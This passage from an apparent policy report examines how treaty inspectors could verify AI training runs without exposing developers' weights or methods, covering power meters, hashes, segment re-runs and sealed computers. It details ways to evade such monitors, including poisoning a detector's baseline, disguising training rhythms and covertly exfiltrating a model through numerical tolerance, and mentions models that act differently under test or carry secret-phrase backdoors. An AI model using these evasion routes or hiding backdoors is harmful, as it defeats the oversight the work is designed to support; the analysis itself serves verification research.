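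METR had secured the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. But readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations. This was also an easy case, because Anthropic chose to cooperate and METR did not have to answer to any rival government.

### How well developers can guard their secrets

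RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) sets out five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. The 2026 RAND study extends these levels to training methods.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | Examples of added protection for methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection on important computers |
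| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Sharing research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Formal classification; no personal devices; monitoring for unusual staff behaviour |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated networks; soundproof rooms; two people present for access to the most sensitive methods |
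| 5 | The most capable states, in their highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Work only at approved sites; security-cleared staff; nobody with access to more than one top compartment |

Developers can keep weights entirely on guarded servers, as RAND's second level for weights requires. They can't do the same with methods, which also exist in code, documents, messages and researchers' heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore added six routes of attack to those in the 2024 report, including former employees, people who coax secrets out of staff in conversation, and people who read over someone's shoulder. Their main remedy is to divide the research into compartments so that few people know all of it.

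Inspections would conflict with such a system. To judge whether a developer had broken a treaty, inspectors might need an overview of the whole training process, which level five is meant to prevent anyone from having. They would also bring outside equipment into rooms where level four bans it, and some might be nationals of states that the developer is trying to keep out.

The levels are based largely on the judgement of experts (20 in the 2026 study) rather than a count of actual thefts. Those experts agreed that insiders and human spies were among the greatest risks to training methods, but disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the disruption. Most leading developers may already have many of the measures for the lower levels. The highest level was little more than an outline in 2024. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn it into detailed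 requirements for AI data centres.

Known incidents suggest that both insiders and outsiders are a concern. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Security Management, a trade magazine, reported that in April 2026 Anthropic investigated claims that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, a model with advanced hacking skills that it had released only to selected organisations. Unauthorised use is less serious than copying a model's weights, but it can still leak some of the model's abilities.

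One way to extract those abilities is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the US Senate that distillation is not inherently wrong. Google, for example, uses it to make cheaper versions of its own models. But in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since 2024 (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". When the White House made a similar accusation in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

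It is unclear how much the companies gained, and Axios noted doubts about how well distilled models hold up. But distillation needs much less data than copying the weights. A billion tokens at about four bytes each take up 4 gigabytes, which a connection of one megabit a second could transfer in about nine hours. Inspectors add little to this risk if they test a model that is already available to customers, because a thief can open an account. If they test an unreleased model, the developer also has to limit how many answers they can take away.

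### Requirements for a confidentiality regime

Investigating a leak afterwards would help an AI developer even less than it helps a chemical company. Weights can spread around the world in an afternoon, and a competitor can use a stolen method without leaving any visible trace in its product. A confidentiality regime for AI would therefore have to prevent most leaks, and would need to meet at least these requirements:

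1. No copy of the weights leaves the developer's control, even once. An outside laboratory can return or destroy a chemical sample, but nobody could prove that it had deleted every copy of the weights.
2. The developer and the inspectorate control everything that leaves the site, including storage devices, network traffic and answers from unreleased models.
3. Inspectors know enough to recognise a violation but see as little as possible of the methods they could remember and use. For what they do see, a ban on working for other developers could help, because many methods lose their value within a few years. It would not stop an inspector from passing on a method the same evening.
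4. Secrets stay protected from rival governments that belong to the same organisation. Training methods could not safely go to every member state, as OPCW declarations do.
5. The inspectorate's own computers and instruments are at least as secure as the systems they inspect. Otherwise an attacker who could not break into a developer would attack the inspectorate instead.
6. Someone other than the developer can examine what it has withheld, in case it is hiding a violation.
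7. Inspectors can check how people use a model without reading conversations that identify them, since customers cannot negotiate the terms of the inspection.

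## Inspecting AI developers without taking their secrets

Inspectors who only count chips threaten an AI developer's secrets much less than inspectors who have to judge its training code. The risk to those secrets therefore depends partly on what a treaty requires inspectors to determine.

| Question | What inspectors need | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Locations, owners and serial numbers | The size of each computing centre, and its position if someone wants to bomb it |
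| How much computing did a training run use? | The number of chips, how long they ran and how hard they worked | The scale and timing of the run |
| Did the developer carry out the required safety tests? | Test results, or a chance to repeat the tests | What an unreleased model can do |
| Is the declared run the one that took place? | Code, data and saved copies of the weights, at least for a machine to check | Almost everything, if the machine leaks |
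| Did the run use a forbidden method? | An understanding of the code | The training methods themselves |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so most laboratories would not be inspected. It describes six largely independent ways to check such projects: security features in the chips, network taps, power meters and similar sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest, but they work only if employees know about a violation and either report it or fail to hide it when interviewed. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems.

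### The available techniques

Most of the proposed techniques resemble something that nuclear or chemical inspectors already do.

| Technique | What inspectors see | What stays hidden | Closest precedent | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and sealing chips | Numbers, locations, broken seals | All software and data | IAEA seals and cameras | Feasible for new chips, harder for those already sold |
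| Measuring power and network traffic | Signs of activity | Weights, code and data | Scales that report from a French enrichment plant | Tests on single chips, simulations of data centres |
| Hashes of training records | Short strings of characters | The records | Centrifuge drawings under joint seal | Routine technology, tried on small training runs |
| Re-running random pieces of training | Match or no match | Weights, code and data | Information barriers and random selective access | Prototypes with up to 7 billion parameters |
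| Reading code on the premises | The code | The weights | Reading centrifuge drawings at the plant | Possible now, but inspectors remember what they read |
| Testing a model in a secure facility | Agreed results | The weights | Blinded chemical analysis | Pilot projects |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proof that a statement is true | Everything else | Zero-knowledge comparison of warheads | Far too slow for training large models |

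To track chips from the factory to the scrapyard, inspectors could check random samples and use cameras and identity marks that are hard to forge. Owners of the millions of chips already in use would have to account for them retrospectively. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, the treaty body could limit how fast chips exchange data. Training on many chips requires constant, rapid exchange, whereas a finished model can answer users with much less. Inspectors could enforce the limit by examining cables and switches, without learning anything about the model.

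Inspectors looking for hidden chips would still need to visit undeclared sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, six of which include challenge inspections, which the CWC allows but no state is known to have used.

### What a power meter can show

A power sensor shows how hard a chip is working without reading anything it computes. In a large training run, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which produces a recognisable rhythm. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached a probe to one NVIDIA H200 chip and told training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. They then disguised training in four ways. For three of these, their improved detector caught at least 99 per cent of the training, even with no prior examples of the disguise being tested.

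Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector on one chip's supply current while the chip was idle or answering users. It flagged any other pattern, so Kimpson did not have to anticipate how a developer might disguise training. The detector caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

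That would still be too many false alarms for a large data centre. If 100,000 chips each had such a monitor and the same error rate, inspectors would receive

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,400 false alarms an hour.

Inspectors would have to look for alarms on many chips at once. Kimpson compares a single alarm to an anomaly in IAEA safeguards, which gives inspectors a reason to ask questions but doesn't establish a violation.

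The monitor also failed if recordings of training were mixed into the recordings of permitted work that set its alarm threshold. Kimpson set the threshold with 340 five-second recordings of permitted work. Adding 18 recordings of training made the monitor miss all of the best-hidden training, without raising any extra alarms. Inspectors would therefore have to be present when the original recordings are made, much as they would have to authenticate a reference warhead. The experiment used one chip and a very small model, and the hypothetical cheater did not adapt to the monitor.

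A meter on the power supply of a whole building would be easier to install. In simulations by Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026), such a meter detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The most effective disguise, varying the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of the runs. In small experiments, this disguise increased the computing needed for training by 93 to 267 per cent. No one has yet tested the method on a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm of power use would cause false alarms.

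Power readings can expose some of a developer's confidential information. The rhythm of power use depends on the size of the model and how the developer has divided the work among chips, so a detailed recording reveals something about both. The recordings should stay on site, with only summaries going to the inspectorate.

### Fingerprints and re-runs

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A common type is 32 bytes long, whether the file is a sentence or a terabyte of weights. Changing anything in the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. An inspector could still guess a short record, such as a training setting, and check whether its hash matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it.

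In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose hashing everything that enters or leaves a data centre, building on the "digital perimeters" that Harack and colleagues at Oxford proposed in 2025. Inspectors would receive only the hashes. The developer would keep the original data and, when asked, submit a random selection to a secure facility that checks it without showing it to the inspectors. If the developer had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing this. Nobody has built the system, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months.

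Hashes prevent a developer from changing a record later, but the record may have been false from the start. Inspectors can check this by re-running part of the training. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a procedure in which the trainer divides a run into segments, saves the state of the model at the start of each one and hashes the saved data. After the hashing, a random draw selects the segments to check. The trainer keeps the data for those segments and deletes the rest. The checker restores a saved state, repeats the recorded steps and compares the result with the recorded one.

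Even an honest re-run may not match the original exactly. Computers round most results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and different chips add in different orders. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore accepts small numerical differences, and *OVIG* (2026) also allows for variation between types of hardware.

A cheat can exploit that tolerance. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that when inspectors re-run a model's answers to users, the tolerance lets an operator hide about 0.1 bits in each token. In a data centre where 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that adds up to

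200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second.

At that rate, the operator could smuggle out a secretly trained one-terabyte model in 2.3 days.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed the need to tolerate differences in results by forcing every type of processor to add numbers in the same order. Anyone with ordinary hardware can repeat a step from the training of their 1.6-billion-parameter model and get exactly the same result. The method slows computation somewhat. They published everything about the model, so they had no secrets to protect.

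Keeping the necessary records seems practical, at least for small models. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), the trainer records a fingerprint of every update and repeats some updates chosen at random. On a model with two billion parameters, this added at most 19 per cent to training time and 11 per cent to the memory required.

Checkers can also concentrate on segments that look suspicious. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports that this cut the typical audit time by 49 and 67 per cent in tests where the trainer had changed the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. But it increased the time by 38 per cent when the trainer skipped updates in a way that didn't look suspicious. Inspectors who cannot predict how a developer might cheat should probably choose most segments at random.

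A zero-knowledge proof would avoid re-runs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a version in which the trainer publishes hashes of the data, the rules and the models before and after training, along with a proof that training the first model on that data under those rules produced the second. The obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proof. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove one update of a model with 10 million parameters. A model with a trillion parameters is 100,000 times as large. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, proving one update would take about a day, and proving 100,000 updates would take roughly 300 years.

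### One inspection from declaration to finding

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations and requires large models to pass five safety tests before release. A developer declares a run of 8 × 10²⁵ operations on 20,000 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes about 116 days.

Before the training run starts, inspectors count the chips, seal the servers and install power meters. The developer divides the run into 10,000 segments of about 17 minutes each. If each saved state takes up 10 terabytes, keeping all of them would require 100,000 terabytes of storage, so only a random sample is kept. At the end of each day, the developer gives the inspectors one hash that covers the day's 86 or so segments, and the two sides then draw the segments to keep. Each side commits to a secret number before either reveals theirs, and the combined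 numbers determine the selection, so neither side can control it.

After the run, a sealed computer with 1,000 chips of the same type repeats the selected segments. It has a twentieth of the original run's computing power, so each segment takes about 5.6 hours.

| Segments re-run | Time needed | Share of the original computing | Chance of detection if 5% of segments are false | Chance if 1% are false |
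|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 days | 0.2% | 64% | 18% |
| 60 | 14 days | 0.6% | 95% | 45% |
| 300 | 69 days | 3% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

The inspectors choose 60, and all of them match. This is good evidence that most of the declared run took place as recorded, but it does not rule out a second run on the same chips. The power meters show 126 days of heavy use, ten more than the declared run explains. In those ten days, the chips could have performed another

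20,000 × 864,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 0.7 × 10²⁵ operations,

which would bring the total to 8.7 × 10²⁵. Even if the chips had worked twice as efficiently during the extra days, the total would be 9.4 × 10²⁵. The developer has stayed below the limit at this site, whatever it did in that time. Had the unexplained activity lasted more than 29 days, the inspectors could not have ruled out a violation.

Finally, the sealed computer checks that the finished weights match the last hash and runs the five safety tests on them. The model passes. The following items leave the site:

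| Item | Approximate size | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| List of chip and seal numbers | 400 kilobytes | The size and age of the computing centre |
| 116 daily hashes, one hash of the finished model, and the random numbers for the draws | 8 kilobytes | Nothing about the contents, if the developer added secret random numbers before hashing |
| Daily totals of chip activity | 1 kilobyte | When the run started, paused and finished |
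| Results of the 60 re-runs | 60 bits | Whether the records were accurate |
| Results of the five safety tests | 5 bits | Whether the model passed |
| Two-page finding, which the developer has read | 6 kilobytes | The scale of the run and the unexplained activity |
| The inspectors' memories | Impossible to measure | The layout of the building and anything they saw or overheard |

The sealed computer, its disks, the detailed power recordings and the inspectors' working notes stay behind. The files that leave are less than a millionth the size of a one-terabyte model, so they cannot contain the weights. Someone who had tampered with the sealed computer could hide only about seven letters of text in the 60 re-run results. The written finding is long enough to describe a valuable training method, so the developer has to read it and not just check its length.

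The inspectorate could later check a random sample of answers to find out whether the developer is offering customers the model that passed. *IMMACULATE* (2026) gives the example of a company that uses the wrong model for a tenth of its answers. If each check has a 1 per cent chance of recognising an answer from the wrong model, about 3,000 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing the company.

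This inspection would not detect training at a secret site. It also requires that re-running work as well for models with a trillion parameters as it has for those with a few billion, and that both sides trust the sealed computer.

### Who builds the trusted computer

Developers and inspectors would not trust each other with the sealed computer, just as nuclear-weapon states and inspectors do not trust each other with an information barrier. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectorate supply and operate the machine while the developer, or someone it trusts, controls the room around it. The developer can block radio signals, limit what passes through the cables and stop anyone from removing the disks, which it would probably never let leave. At the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues cite, 1,000 chips would cost $30 million.

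The inspectorate still needs chips it can trust. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and a Chinese inspector might suspect that an American design contains a hidden function, or vice versa. The inspectors could imitate the developer's chips in software on simpler hardware, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this would be about 10,000 times slower. At that speed, a segment that normally takes 5.6 hours to re-run would take more than six years.

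The method used for OPEN-1B suggests a better solution. If different processors can produce exactly the same result, each side can put its own computer in the sealed room, and both can repeat the same segment. A false match would then require both computers to be faulty or rigged in the same way. The developer would have to train its model with this method from the beginning and accept the loss of speed.

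Cankaya and colleagues avoid a shared processor when recording network traffic. Optical splitters, which divide a light signal without electronics, let each side watch what the other side's equipment sends. The developer can confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors, and the inspectors can confirm that nobody has altered them. But somebody still has to check the data behind the hashes, which again requires a trusted computer.

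The developer's own chips could carry out more of the checks if their security features were reliable. "Confidential computing" lets a chip run an agreed program on encrypted data and sign the result, without showing the data to either side. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges it better suited to checks on a single chip than to checks on a large training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no documentation that Anthropic or OpenAI offered confidential computing to customers.

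Such features also have a poor record against skilled attackers. According to Baker and colleagues, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers can't repair some flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million AI chips would cost about $120 billion.

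### What inspectors remember

Enforcing a ban on particular methods probably requires someone to read the code, unlike re-running a training segment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that developers submit their training on monitored chips, including all the code, to inspectors who would look for forbidden new methods. The inspectors could read the code on the developer's premises and leave their notes there, as IAEA inspectors do with centrifuge drawings, but an expert who can recognise a new method can usually remember it without notes.

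Showing each inspector only part of the code might hide a violation, and a ban on working for other developers would not stop an inspector who is secretly working for a government.

An AI model could read the code instead. It would run on the sealed computer and report only whether the code contained anything on an agreed list. The inspectors could then erase the model's memory, whereas a human reader would remember some of the code. However, a developer might mislead the model with deceptive code, and the two sides would have to agree on which model to trust. Human experts would probably still have to examine any suspicious passage the model found, but they would read much less.

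A treaty could avoid most of this by limiting computing power instead of methods, but such a limit becomes less effective as methods improve. Governments may eventually have to choose between repeatedly lowering the limit and letting inspectors read some of the code.

### Weaknesses in current cryptography

Many of these techniques depend on cryptography, but in December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly disclosed that unreleased models had helped their researchers find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. Matishak and Martin (2026) report that US agencies had already warned that the discoveries affected some systems in use but were not an "immediate and widespread threat".

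The statement does not mention hashes, but it says that the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. NIST (2026), the American standards institute that published those standards, remains confident in their security. The standards use common hash functions, so a serious flaw in those functions would probably have affected the standards too. The fingerprints in the imaginary inspection are therefore probably safe.

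Digital signatures are more of a concern. Chips use them to show that they run approved software, and inspectors could use them to show that a report is genuine. If the weaknesses affect a signature method built permanently into a chip, the chip's owner may have to replace it. Older types of zero-knowledge proof may also rely on mathematics that the post-quantum standards avoid.

The two companies that know about the weaknesses are among those an inspectorate would most want to inspect. They told the US government first, and a rival government might reasonably wonder whether an American developer could forge a signature that the rival's own experts considered secure. An inspectorate starting now should use the post-quantum standards and make its equipment easy to update. It should also rehash old training records with a newer function before anyone breaks the old one, because it cannot repair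 a record once someone has forged it.

### How much of the model inspectors should see

A model that passes five tests may still be dangerous in ways the tests do not cover. It may behave differently when it detects a test, or it may refuse harmful requests but comply after slight retraining. A developer could also build in a hidden response to a secret phrase. Donaghy and colleagues cite research showing that this may take only a few training examples, and testers who do not know the phrase are very unlikely to find the response.

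This is a good argument for letting inspectors examine the weights instead of only questioning the model. With the weights, they could study what happens inside the model as it answers, or retrain a copy to see which abilities its safeguards had hidden. METR's experience at Anthropic also suggests that narrow access leaves out a lot, since the company would not let METR publish most of the evidence it found most informative.

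Inspectors can have all this access without taking the weights away. They could load the weights onto the sealed computer, run whatever analysis they like and leave with only the results. Ten inspectors who each read 100 pages of output a day for ten days would see the equivalent of about 0.003 per cent of a one-terabyte model. They might still learn a good deal about how the developer had trained it, so deeper access in a sealed room mainly puts the training methods at risk.

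Baker and colleagues suggest stricter limits for routine tests. The developer could confirm that a test produces only "pass" or "fail", and approve a program that runs the model but cannot read individual weights at will. The inspectors could keep their test questions secret so that the developer cannot prepare the model for them.

Those limits suit known dangers, but a test that returns only "pass" or "fail" can't describe a danger nobody expected. Chemical inspectors face the same problem when a substance is missing from their library, and they can ask the host to switch to open mode. An AI developer might agree to something similar if an unexplained test result was delaying the release of a valuable model. But it would have more to lose than a chemical company, and inspectors from a rival country would find it harder to get consent.
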